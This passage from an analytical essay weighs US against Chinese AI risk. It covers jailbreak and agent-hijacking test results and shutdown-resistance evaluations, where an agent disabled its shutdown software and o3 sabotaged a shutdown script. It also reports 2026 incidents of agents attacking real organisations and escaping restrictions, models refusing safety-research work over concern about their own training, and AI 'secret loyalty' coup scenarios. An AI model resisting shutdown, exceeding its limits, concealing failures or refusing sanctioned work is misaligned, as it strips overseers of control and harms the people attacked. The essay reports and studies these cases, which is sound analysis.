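China's record gives some support to this objection. It has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, it has one acknowledged military base overseas, in Djibouti, and its stated policy is never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States has fought several wars since then and has bases around the world. However, China claims Taiwan and refuses to rule out taking it by force. Its past restraint may also reflect its past weakness. The United States had a small army in 1895, and within five years it had taken the Philippines from Spain and was fighting Filipinos who wanted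 independence. A country's behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of what it would do with a superintelligence, which no country has ever had.

Lock-in might not require conquest. Amodei describes a world divided into several autocratic blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where no bloc can defeat the others but each can hold down its own people. This would be an existential catastrophe only if the democracies became autocracies too, which would probably require some internal failure.

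A Chinese official who believed Amodei's account of what a lead in AI can do would have good reason to fear an American lead. Amodei wants his coalition of democracies to be militarily superior and to use its intelligence services to weaken autocratic governments from within.

### Anthropic's evidence and its two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* paper gives examples of how the Party already uses AI. In Xinjiang, the western region where most Uyghurs live, state security agencies use facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. Anthropic says this allows repression on a scale that people alone could not manage, and that exports of the technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent.

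Xinjiang is the best evidence in the paper because it shows what the Party was willing to do to a whole population when it had the tools. It is weaker evidence that machines can replace enforcers, because the crackdown also relied on tens of thousands of newly recruited police and on camp guards. So far, AI has helped the people who carry out the repression, but the Party still needs them.

Anthropic also says the Party uses AI to hack large companies and government agencies. If a Chinese laboratory had built something like Mythos Preview first, Beijing would have had first access to a system that finds and combines software flaws by itself, and could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. That would have been a serious loss for the United States. But the United States also hacks other governments, and it had first access to Mythos.

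The People's Liberation Army has bought DeepSeek models, but these purchases are weak evidence about superintelligence. Anthropic's concern about the army is how quickly it could field new capabilities. It expects that a regime could field one, such as autonomous targeting, within weeks. That seems plausible for new software on drones an army already has, but much less so for new kinds of drones.

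The paper then describes one possible 2028 in which the United States has blocked China's access to American chips and models, and another in which it has left the loopholes open.

| | A commanding American lead | Neck and neck |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in models | 12 to 24 months and growing | A few months |
| World market | American AI nearly everywhere, with Chinese firms selling mainly to a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese models in Huawei and Alibaba data centres, especially in poorer countries |
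| Hacking | Defenders reduce China's access to their systems | China gains access to more infrastructure in most countries |
| Influence | Democracies set the rules, and Washington has leverage over Beijing | China deploys AI faster, and the balance of power shifts towards it |

Neither column describes a world dictatorship. An introduction to the paper says that China catches up with and even overtakes the United States in the second scenario, but in the scenario itself Chinese models are still slightly behind. Anthropic also calls the word "race" misleading, because there is no finish line after which one side has won for good. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's fear of a runaway advantage. If the competition never ends, the democracies could recover from falling a few months behind in 2028.

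The second scenario would reduce American power and do even more harm to dissidents in China and its client states. It would be existential only if the steps that Amodei describes and Bauschard doubts also happened. The first scenario doesn't specify what would stop an American president from abusing an advantage that no other country could match.

Anthropic sells AI in competition with Chinese companies, and in the scenario it prefers, it would have almost no Chinese competition in most of the world. It also has government customers. The Decoder reports that it had a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, so Amodei is partly describing his own business when he says democracies should arm themselves with AI. The evidence from Xinjiang doesn't depend on Anthropic, because journalists and researchers documented it first. But Anthropic invented the two scenarios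 and attaches no probabilities to them.

### Could it happen in the United States?

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the groups he worries about, because it combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a surveillance state. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second. Other autocracies with large data centres come third, since they could seize the machines, and AI companies, including his own, come fourth.

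Democracies normally have safeguards against turning the army or the intelligence services on their own citizens. Amodei worries that a government could get around those safeguards because AI tools need so few operators, and he says some democracies are already letting the safeguards erode. He would completely ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He would allow autonomous weapons under close scrutiny, but fears that too few people would have "fingers on the button".

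Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought examined this danger in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy, and they describe three ways in which AI makes this easier:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. He no longer needs to persuade anyone to join a coup.
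- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI project builds systems that appear to obey the law but secretly serve him. Military robots could pass every security test and turn on the government after the army deploys them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or a government have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design, and they build up their power until they can take over.

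The first method would work in Washington through the same lock-in mechanism as in Beijing. The second is perhaps more of a danger in the United States, where private companies build the most advanced AI and might sell it to the army. A Chinese executive has less freedom to build a private power base, because the Party already supervises his company. But a Chinese leader could use the first method against the Party itself, because an obedient AI could make nearly all of its roughly 100 million members unnecessary.

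The United States already uses AI in war and law enforcement. In 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. By 2024, American commanders acknowledged that such software had helped them find targets for air strikes in the Middle East. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's model Claude runs on classified networks through Palantir, which also supplies software that immigration officers use to track down migrants. Palantir therefore serves both the security services and domestic law enforcement, though this doesn't mean that immigration officers use Claude.

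None of this is comparable to Xinjiang, but the law might allow much more. Amodei thinks the American government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Nobody could once have listened to so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out how loyal each speaker was. Foreigners outside the United States have even less protection, because the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches mostly doesn't cover them.

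### Would courts, elections and a free press survive?

*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* is a 2025 question on the forum LessWrong from someone who is neither American nor Chinese, asking whether anyone had justified the belief that American AGI would be better. Several replies were about checks on power. The United States has voters, judges, journalists and non-profits who can expose abuses and help stop them, while China has censorship and state-controlled media. One reply cited the Chinese Communist Party's suppression of information about the origins of COVID-19 as a sign of how it would handle an AI accident. Another objected that the leading AI laboratories in both countries publish little and are equally opaque.

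American checks on power have worked under pressure in ways that are hard to imagine in China. After President Trump lost the 2020 election, he asked Georgia's chief election official to find more votes and Vice President Pence to reject electoral votes that Joe Biden had won. Both refused, and judges, including some Trump had appointed, rejected his supporters' lawsuits. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended that programme two years later.

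But in both cases the check was a person who said no. If software that obeyed the president had counted and certified the votes, no official would have been in a position to refuse him. Courts depend on officials to carry out their rulings, and the press depends on insiders who are willing to talk. If the agency had used AI analysts loyal to its director, it might have had no employee like Snowden to reveal the programme.

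American institutions would therefore probably not survive if a president could replace enough of the government with AI loyal only to him. But they offer a better chance of preventing that while the government still needs people. For example, Congress and the courts could require military AI to refuse illegal orders, and Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Nobody outside the Chinese Communist Party could impose such limits on it. Some of its leaders might want them anyway, because an AI that obeyed only one man would threaten his colleagues first.

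One of the LessWrong replies points out that Americans can change their government every four years, and so would get a couple of chances to correct course before anything became permanent. Whether they would get those chances depends on how fast AI advances. A ten-year transition from useful AI to superintelligence would include at least two presidential elections, but a one-year transition might include none.

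Under the earlier invented odds, an American company has an 85% chance of building the first superintelligence and a Chinese company has a 15% chance. China then poses the larger risk of permanent tyranny only if a Chinese winner is more than 5.7 times as likely as an American one to impose it on the world. Someone who gives an American winner a 2% chance of doing so would have to give a Chinese winner more than about 11%, which seems easy to believe. Someone who gives the American winner 10% would have to give the Chinese winner more than 57%, which takes much more confidence in each step from a lead in AI to world domination.

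On the evidence so far, an obedient superintelligence seems more dangerous under the Chinese government's control than under the American government's. China already has one-party rule and a surveillance state, and it has no independent institution that could dismantle either. But the difference shrinks as AI replaces the people American checks depend on. For China to pose the larger risk, the difference must also be large enough to outweigh the greater chance that the United States builds superintelligence first.

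### What each future might be like

Even a permanent regime could be more or less pleasant to live under. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* predicts that the average person would be fairly well off in a future the Party controls. Its author thinks a superintelligence could plan an economy well enough to avoid disasters like Mao's Great Leap Forward, which caused mass famine. Rulers who knew that nobody could overthrow them might also tolerate more dissent, because if tiny drones could stop any violent rebellion, they would have less need to police what people think.

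Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* gives a reason to doubt that last point. It observes that the regimes of the twentieth century needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power. Most of it was meant to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. A ruler with that ambition wouldn't stop just because he felt safe. Even the forum essay says that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed when firmly in control.

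The essay's argument about minorities is harder to accept. It calls their persecution tragic but says it would hardly affect the total value of a future with trillions of people, because most of those people would be culturally Han Chinese. The Party might have assimilated the minorities by then, or left them out of space settlement. This follows from the essay's utilitarian view, but anyone who thinks destroying a people is a great wrong in itself will see that outcome as part of the catastrophe.

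The author still prefers an American lead, mainly because they expect less moral progress under the Party. Over the past few centuries, people have come to take the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously, and the author has the impression that most of these changes began in the West. If the best possible future depends on moral ideas that nobody has had yet, a society that tolerates strange opinions is more likely to find them. Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage and is far more liberal, which suggests that the obstacle is the Party, not Chinese culture. The author thinks the difference between a fairly good future and an excellent one could be enormous, because it would affect everyone who ever lived in that future.

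That comparison assumes the West would stay liberal. In the comments, one reader doubts that Western government would survive AGI wherever it was built, and leans slightly towards the Chinese future despite their family's history with the Party. The reader also worries about Western belief in eternal punishment, which a superintelligence could make real. Another participant replied with a survey in which 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme, everlasting punishment, compared with 10–14% of Americans. As that participant acknowledged, online surveys on such abstract questions are unreliable, but the results give no reason to expect a kinder future from China.

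People also disagree about who would share the wealth. One of the LessWrong commenters expects a Chinese AGI to distribute it more equally, because American productivity gains have gone mostly to the very rich. Another points out that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism" and prefers spending on industry to giving consumers money. The same commenter adds that if AI made most Americans poor, they could vote for a completely different economic policy.

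The person who asked the LessWrong question couldn't vote in either country. For someone in Nairobi or Jakarta, American elections would help only if American voters cared about foreigners, and the Constitution would offer little protection against American surveillance. An American superintelligence would probably still be better for that person, since Americans who objected to its treatment of foreigners could campaign openly to change it. But neither government has promised the rest of the world a say in what such a system does.

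## Who would notice and stop a dangerous system?

If nobody can control a superintelligence, its builder's politics won't affect how it behaves, but they may affect whether anyone notices the danger beforehand. The developer has to test for warning signs, and someone with the power to shut the system down has to learn about them in time. In an earlier example, Chinese developers had a 40% chance of losing control of a superintelligence and American developers had a 20% chance. Nobody can measure those chances yet, but there is some evidence about which country's companies and officials are more likely to catch a problem.

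### What companies publish

American companies publish more of their safety testing. Anthropic's *2028* paper reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The other ten may have run tests and kept the results private.

In autumn 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis made a larger count, checking 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found a published safety result for 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

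The 3.6% probably makes the companies look worse than they are. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions, so a company that tested its main model and then released it in ten sizes would score one out of ten. The total also includes 116 research models. SemiAnalysis didn't give a comparable figure for American companies.

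Another, more telling finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results covering cyberattacks, biological dangers and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published safety reports with some of their major models. DeepSeek says in its public documentation that it evaluates its models and stages attacks on them, but outsiders haven't seen the results and can't check them.

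The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers company practices more broadly. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Beijing, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The "existential safety" column below covers each company's plans for preventing a catastrophe, monitoring of its own systems, and safety research.

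| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | F |
| xAI | United States | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | F |
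| Mistral | France | F | F | F |

American companies take the first four places, but xAI ranks below two of the three Chinese companies. On the index's numerical scale, Anthropic is about two points ahead of xAI, while Meta is less than one point ahead of DeepSeek. If the grades are at all accurate, it matters a great deal which American company builds a superintelligence first.

The grades reward openness, so a careful but secretive company would do badly. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. None of the three Chinese companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai) has published a full safety framework, a document setting out which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to Chinese regulation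 and calls leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity".

The previous edition of the index, which Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* covers, found that China's binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some indicators.

No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, and the panel called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it is probably a hard marker, but the same panel marked both countries' companies. Its low opinion of them all suggests that the best American developers are ahead in effort but not close to a solution.

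### Refusing harmful requests

Most tests that compare American and Chinese models measure how easily someone could misuse them. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, gave models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its restrictions. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

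CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions where an agent will read them, such as in an email. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as those running on American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

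The US Commerce Secretary presented these results as proof that "American AI dominates", so his department had a political reason to publicise them. But people outside the government found the same weakness. Researchers from the China Media Project report in Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* that they got dangerous instructions out of DeepSeek and Alibaba models in about five minutes, using a simple trick that OpenAI had blocked long before.

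One question in the article is why a country that regulates AI so heavily would trail on something so basic. Perhaps Chinese regulators have paid more attention to politically sensitive answers. A company that must keep its chatbot from discussing the Tiananmen Square protests will put its best people on that problem first.

Newer Chinese models do better on some of these tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) calls the results mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used a jailbreak, and none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working cyberattacks, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones.

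Two models from the Chinese company Moonshot had weaker safeguards. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction far more often than American frontier models. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested its successor, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

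The GLM-5.2 comparison wasn't entirely even. CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters that their companies run for the public, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its service. This makes the comparison an unfair test of how carefully Z.ai treats its own customers, but a realistic test of what a criminal could do with the model, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters.

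### Staying under human control

These results provide little evidence about whether a system would pursue aims of its own. A model that helps a criminal is still doing what a person told it to do, and a model that has escaped human control might have a perfect record of refusing criminals. Hijacking is a little closer to the problem because the user loses control of the agent, but another human gains it.

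A few tests do check for that. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations on an agent powered by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (The Straits Times, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*). When the agent was warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of the tests. The figure fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In a separate long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

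The model did better than DeepSeek's earlier V4 systems in several of the tests. But Fangcun cautioned that it often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use. American models have also resisted shutdown. In 2025 the American group Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script, though it did this much less often when told to allow the shutdown.

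UK AISI also tested whether models would secretly sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports no confirmed sabotage by any of four frontier models. However, two Anthropic models frequently refused to help with the research, giving reasons such as concern about being involved in their own training. An open refusal is much less worrying than sabotage because the researchers know about it.

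The available benchmarks don't support the suspicion that censorship makes Chinese models better liars by training them to give false or evasive answers about politics. In one comparison of open-weight models, the Chinese model GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, at 14.5%, while OpenAI's two gpt-oss models deceived in 47% and 59% of cases. Those two were the only American models in the comparison, and they were not OpenAI's best. In LieCraft, a game in which players have hidden roles, Claude 3.7 deceived others most skilfully, followed by GPT-4o, and the Chinese models did worse. The LieCraft models are old now, and the game measures how well a model can lie, which probably improves with general ability, rather than how often it would lie without being told to.

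A fair comparison would give the best American and Chinese models the same loss-of-control tests, under the same conditions, and repeat them as the models improved. That has been difficult partly because Western testers concentrated on American systems. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment from UK AISI, whose publications had covered only American systems until 2026. The official also recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stalled inside the government.

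There is currently no good evidence that Chinese models are more prone to escape control than American models of the same ability. But fewer people outside the companies are in a position to notice such a tendency in China than in the United States, and the evidence for this is good.

### Models that nobody can recall

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so users can remove their safeguards. CAISI therefore treats its refusal results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Z.ai could train the model better, which would help against casual criminals but not against anyone willing to alter the model.

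UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They tested it on a simulated company network, in an exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average and the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to break into.

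That is well short of an existential threat, but releasing a model's weights is irreversible. If Anthropic found a dangerous flaw in a model that ran only on its own servers, it could switch the model off for everyone. But if Moonshot found the same flaw in Kimi K3 a month after publishing the weights, copies would already be running on computers all over the world, and neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government could recall them. A misaligned open-weight model would already be outside its developer's control, without having to escape.

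Open weights also help the people looking for problems. CAISI could examine GLM-5.2 on its own machines without asking Z.ai's permission, and independent researchers can study an open model's internal workings, which they can't do with a closed model. This is useful while models are weak enough for people to repair the damage. It would be much less useful with a system capable of ending civilisation, because people would discover the danger after the system had been released.

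Whether a company releases its model weights depends only partly on its country. OpenAI has released the weights of its gpt-oss models, and some Chinese companies now keep their best models to themselves. Keeping a model private lets a company shut it down, but makes it harder for outsiders to learn whether a shutdown is needed.

### What the 2026 incidents show

All the best-documented cases of AI agents attacking real targets without permission in 2026 involve American companies. The largest is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR, an American group that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that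 its own agents were probably responsible.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests, dating back to April, that the company had set up incorrectly. UK AISI reported another case that month, according to the technology site Forkast, in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol created fake identities online and tried to persuade real software developers to approve malicious code. The testers had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was harmed. In September, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, according to The Indian Express.

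The companies responded by stopping some of their work. In August OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until the 28th, according to its post "Path to Astra". Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. After another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during training on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. *The Wall Street Journal* reported a few days later that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

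These incidents could mean that American developers are more reckless than Chinese ones, that American AI agents are better at breaking into things, or that American companies admit more of their incidents.

Ability must be part of the explanation, because an agent that gets halfway through a simulated attack is less likely to breach a real company by accident than one that nearly always reaches the end. The problem also seems to grow as models improve. In a full simulation, UK AISI found that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber filters off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Reuters reported in October that Chinese agents had deceived users, evaded restrictions and concealed failures in tests. If Chinese companies build equally capable models with similar training methods, they will probably have similar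 incidents.

Disclosure matters too, though it is harder to judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese companies had had five such incidents and the public had a one in ten chance of learning of each. There would be a 59% chance that the public had heard of none of them. The lack of known Chinese cases is therefore weak evidence that none happened. It still counts for something, because a foreign victim could report an attack, as Hugging Face did, whether or not the developer wanted it to.

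None of this excuses the American companies. However China would handle equally capable systems, American companies are the ones running them now, and they have repeatedly failed to contain them. Some of these failures went unnoticed for days or months. If a superintelligence escaped and went unnoticed for three months, there might be nobody left who could report it.

The pauses are more encouraging, because they show that a leading company will accept delay when its own systems alarm it, even with rivals close behind. But each pause came after the agents had already escaped, and the company alone decided how long it would last. The Future of Life Institute also notes that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, have weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally.

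### Would the Communist Party act sooner?

Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's elite, made an unusual case for trusting Beijing in a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks the Party would be quick to stop a dangerous AI because it is so determined to stay in power. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. The Party fears any force that could undermine its authority, whether it comes from abroad, from Chinese society or from inside the Party.
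2. An AI that people can't control would be such a force, or a rival faction might use it as one.
3. The Party will therefore insist on being able to stop AI, and will put people in government agencies and companies whose job is to do so.
4. Those people will step in early, because the Party would rather lose some economic growth than some of its power.

Shih's main evidence is a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier he expects to oversee AI. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said that China couldn't go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes were, and had to develop both together. Shih is "all but certain" that DeepSeek's headquarters has a person or team who can pull the plug, because every major Chinese internet company does. In the United States, he says, all but one or two private companies are simply trying to reach AGI as fast as they can.

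One attraction of the argument is that it doesn't require anyone to think well of the Party. The more a government wants to keep its power, the less it should tolerate a machine that might take that power away. Xi's warnings about losing control of AI also make the second step more believable.

China's weak point is that the people who could shut down a dangerous AI are watching for forbidden content. When Patel asked what would make them shut one down, Shih's example was an AI that produced content about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement the Party has banned, faster than the censors could remove it. A misaligned system would have no reason to do that. It could answer questions about Party history perfectly while copying itself to other computers, and a censor reading its output would see nothing wrong.

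Patel also pointed out that Chinese officials had reacted to DeepSeek's success with enthusiasm. Chinese technology companies adopted its models as fast as they could, and Xi met its founder and told industry leaders to speed up. Shih answered that the Party wants both the technology and a means of stopping it. That is possible, but the more hospitals and factories rely on a system, the more disruptive it is to switch it off on a suspicion.

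Assigning someone to shut down a dangerous system helps only if the shutdown mechanism works and that person knows when to use it. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, and a flaw in the design of the control rods caused the reactor's power to surge. Soviet specialists had found the flaw three years earlier, but nobody had fixed it or made sure that the operators understood it. Fangcun found a mild version of the same problem in an AI agent, which disabled its shutdown software in 39% of tests.

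### Bad news in a one-party state

The more general objection to Shih is that dictatorships are poor at passing bad news up to their leaders. An engineer who reports that the company's best model seems to be deceiving its testers could delay a project that the local Party secretary has boasted about to Beijing. The engineer, the manager and the official above the manager all worry about causing that delay. Each of them can soften the report a little, until the people with the power to act read only about minor technical difficulties.

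China has tried before to stop local officials from hiding a danger. After officials concealed the spread of SARS in 2003, the government built a computer system through which hospitals could report unusual infections directly to Beijing. But when a new pneumonia appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, hospitals deferred to the city's health officials, who held information back. The police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues in a private chat. About three weeks after the reprimand, on 23 January 2020, the government sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people.

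The outbreak in Wuhan supports both Shih and his critics. Once China's leaders decided that the virus threatened them, they acted faster and more drastically than almost any democracy would have. But they had already lost weeks, even though they had built a system to prevent such delays and had every reason to want the truth. If an AI can copy itself, a delay of a few weeks could matter more than how forcefully the government responds afterwards.

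American employees have more ways to raise the alarm than Chinese employees do. They can go to journalists, Congress or the courts, as well as to their managers. Jacob Coxon's warning when he left Anthropic made national news within days. A Chinese researcher who did the same would risk punishment, and censors might delete the warning before many people read it. Realistically, the researcher would have to report privately to someone more senior and hope that person wants to hear it. The Future of Life Institute urges Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to set up and publicise whistleblower policies.

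American companies also try to keep people quiet. OpenAI used to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign, and the company dropped the threat after the press reported it in 2024. The Future of Life Institute finds Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but says Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

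A public warning also helps only if the people in charge act on it. After Coxon resigned, leading Republicans mostly talked about China. Warnings are more likely to reach the people in charge in the United States than in China, but American leaders are freer to ignore them. A warning may never reach China's leaders, but if it does, they can act on it without first having to persuade a legislature.

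### The power to halt a model

China's written rules for stopping an AI service are stronger than those of the United States. Under measures in force since August 2023, companies whose generative AI could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before offering it to the Chinese public. Regulators can order a company that breaks the rules to suspend its service. The United States has no general requirement of this kind.

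However, the Chinese rules cover what a service does to its users and exclude models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public. According to SemiAnalysis, they don't require developers to assess a model when it becomes very capable. China's AI safety framework of September 2026 warns that models might deceive their evaluators and hide their abilities, as Arab 48 reports, but it imposes no mandatory duties based on capability.

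The Chinese state's capacity to test models also seems limited. In February 2025, several Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main job was to represent China abroad, and that it didn't appear to have the structure to test frontier models independently. In July 2026, Chinese authorities began building their own safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that it addresses problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). These problems have little to do with people losing control of an AI system.

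Beijing doesn't depend on these rules, though. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling shares to the public two days before what would have been the largest such sale in history. Ant's founder had recently criticised the regulators in a speech. A government that can do that to one of the country's most valuable companies can surely order an AI laboratory to turn off its computers, whether or not a regulation mentions loss of control.

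American oversight of powerful models relies mostly on cooperation. CAISI tests American companies' models with the companies' agreement. The White House Accord, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it has no legal force. Some states have binding laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure and fines, and fines would do little to deter a company that believes it is about to build a superintelligence.

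Yet the clearest recent case of a government halting a frontier model is American. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos Preview, and within days the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, according to the Future of Life Institute. The department cited national security and used its export powers. NDTV describes the order as a block on releasing Mythos to foreigners. It says the block was in place by 12 June and the administration lifted it on 30 June. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

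The episode shows that the US government can act within days, without a new law, against a company that Americans are proud of. But its aim was to keep a powerful tool away from foreigners. Export law lets the government control who can use a model, but it is much less clear that officials could use it to make a company stop training one on its own computers in California.

China's registration rules also don't cover systems that are still being trained or tested, which is when the worst American incidents of 2026 happened. Neither country's formal rules would have required a company to get approval before running the agents that attacked Hugging Face. To stop a system at that stage, either government would have to learn about it, most likely from someone inside the company. Beijing could then probably have it shut down just by calling the company. Washington would have to persuade the company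 or find a law that applied. If it did neither, the employee who reported the system could at least tell the public.

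## Weighing loss of control against authoritarian control

If the United States slowed its AI development, its companies and officials would have more time to catch a dangerous system, but China might take the lead. Whether to accept that trade depends on how likely each danger is and how bad it would be. A short formula combines these judgements:

L = p + (1 − p)[q·d + (1 − q)·u]

L is the expected loss from a strategy, on a scale where a good future is 0 and extinction is 1. The chance that people lose control of a superintelligence is p, and the formula counts losing control as a loss of 1. The chance that China leads if they keep control is q. The losses from Chinese and American dominance are d and u. Someone who sets d at 0.25 thinks certain Chinese dominance is as bad as a one-in-four chance of extinction.

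Suppose an American government is choosing between two strategies, with these invented numbers:

| | Racing | Slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing control (p) | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that China leads if control holds (q) | 10% | 40% |

If American dominance would do no harm (u = 0), the expected loss is 0.20 + 0.08d from racing and 0.10 + 0.36d from slowing, so racing is better only if d is more than about 0.36. If American dominance would be a tenth as bad as extinction (u = 0.1), that threshold rises to about 0.42.

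The larger danger also depends on which strategy the government picks. With d at 0.5 and u at 0, racing loses 0.24 and slowing down loses 0.28, so the government should race. Loss of control accounts for 0.20 of the 0.24 lost by racing, while Chinese dominance accounts for 0.18 of the 0.28 lost by slowing down. Someone could therefore want to race because of China and still expect most of the danger from racing to come from losing control of AI.

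### Which disagreements matter most

The next table changes one number at a time, starting from the example with u = 0. It shows how bad Chinese dominance must be before racing becomes the better choice.

| Number changed | Lower value | Racing is better if d exceeds | Higher value | Racing is better if d exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing control when racing (20%) | 15% | 0.18 | 30% | 0.69 |
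| Chance of losing control when slowing (10%) | 5% | 0.50 | 15% | 0.19 |
| Chance that China leads when the US races (10%) | 5% | 0.31 | 20% | 0.50 |
| Chance that China leads when the US slows (40%) | 20% | 1.00 | 60% | 0.22 |
| Loss from American dominance (0) | – | – | 0.3 | 0.55 |

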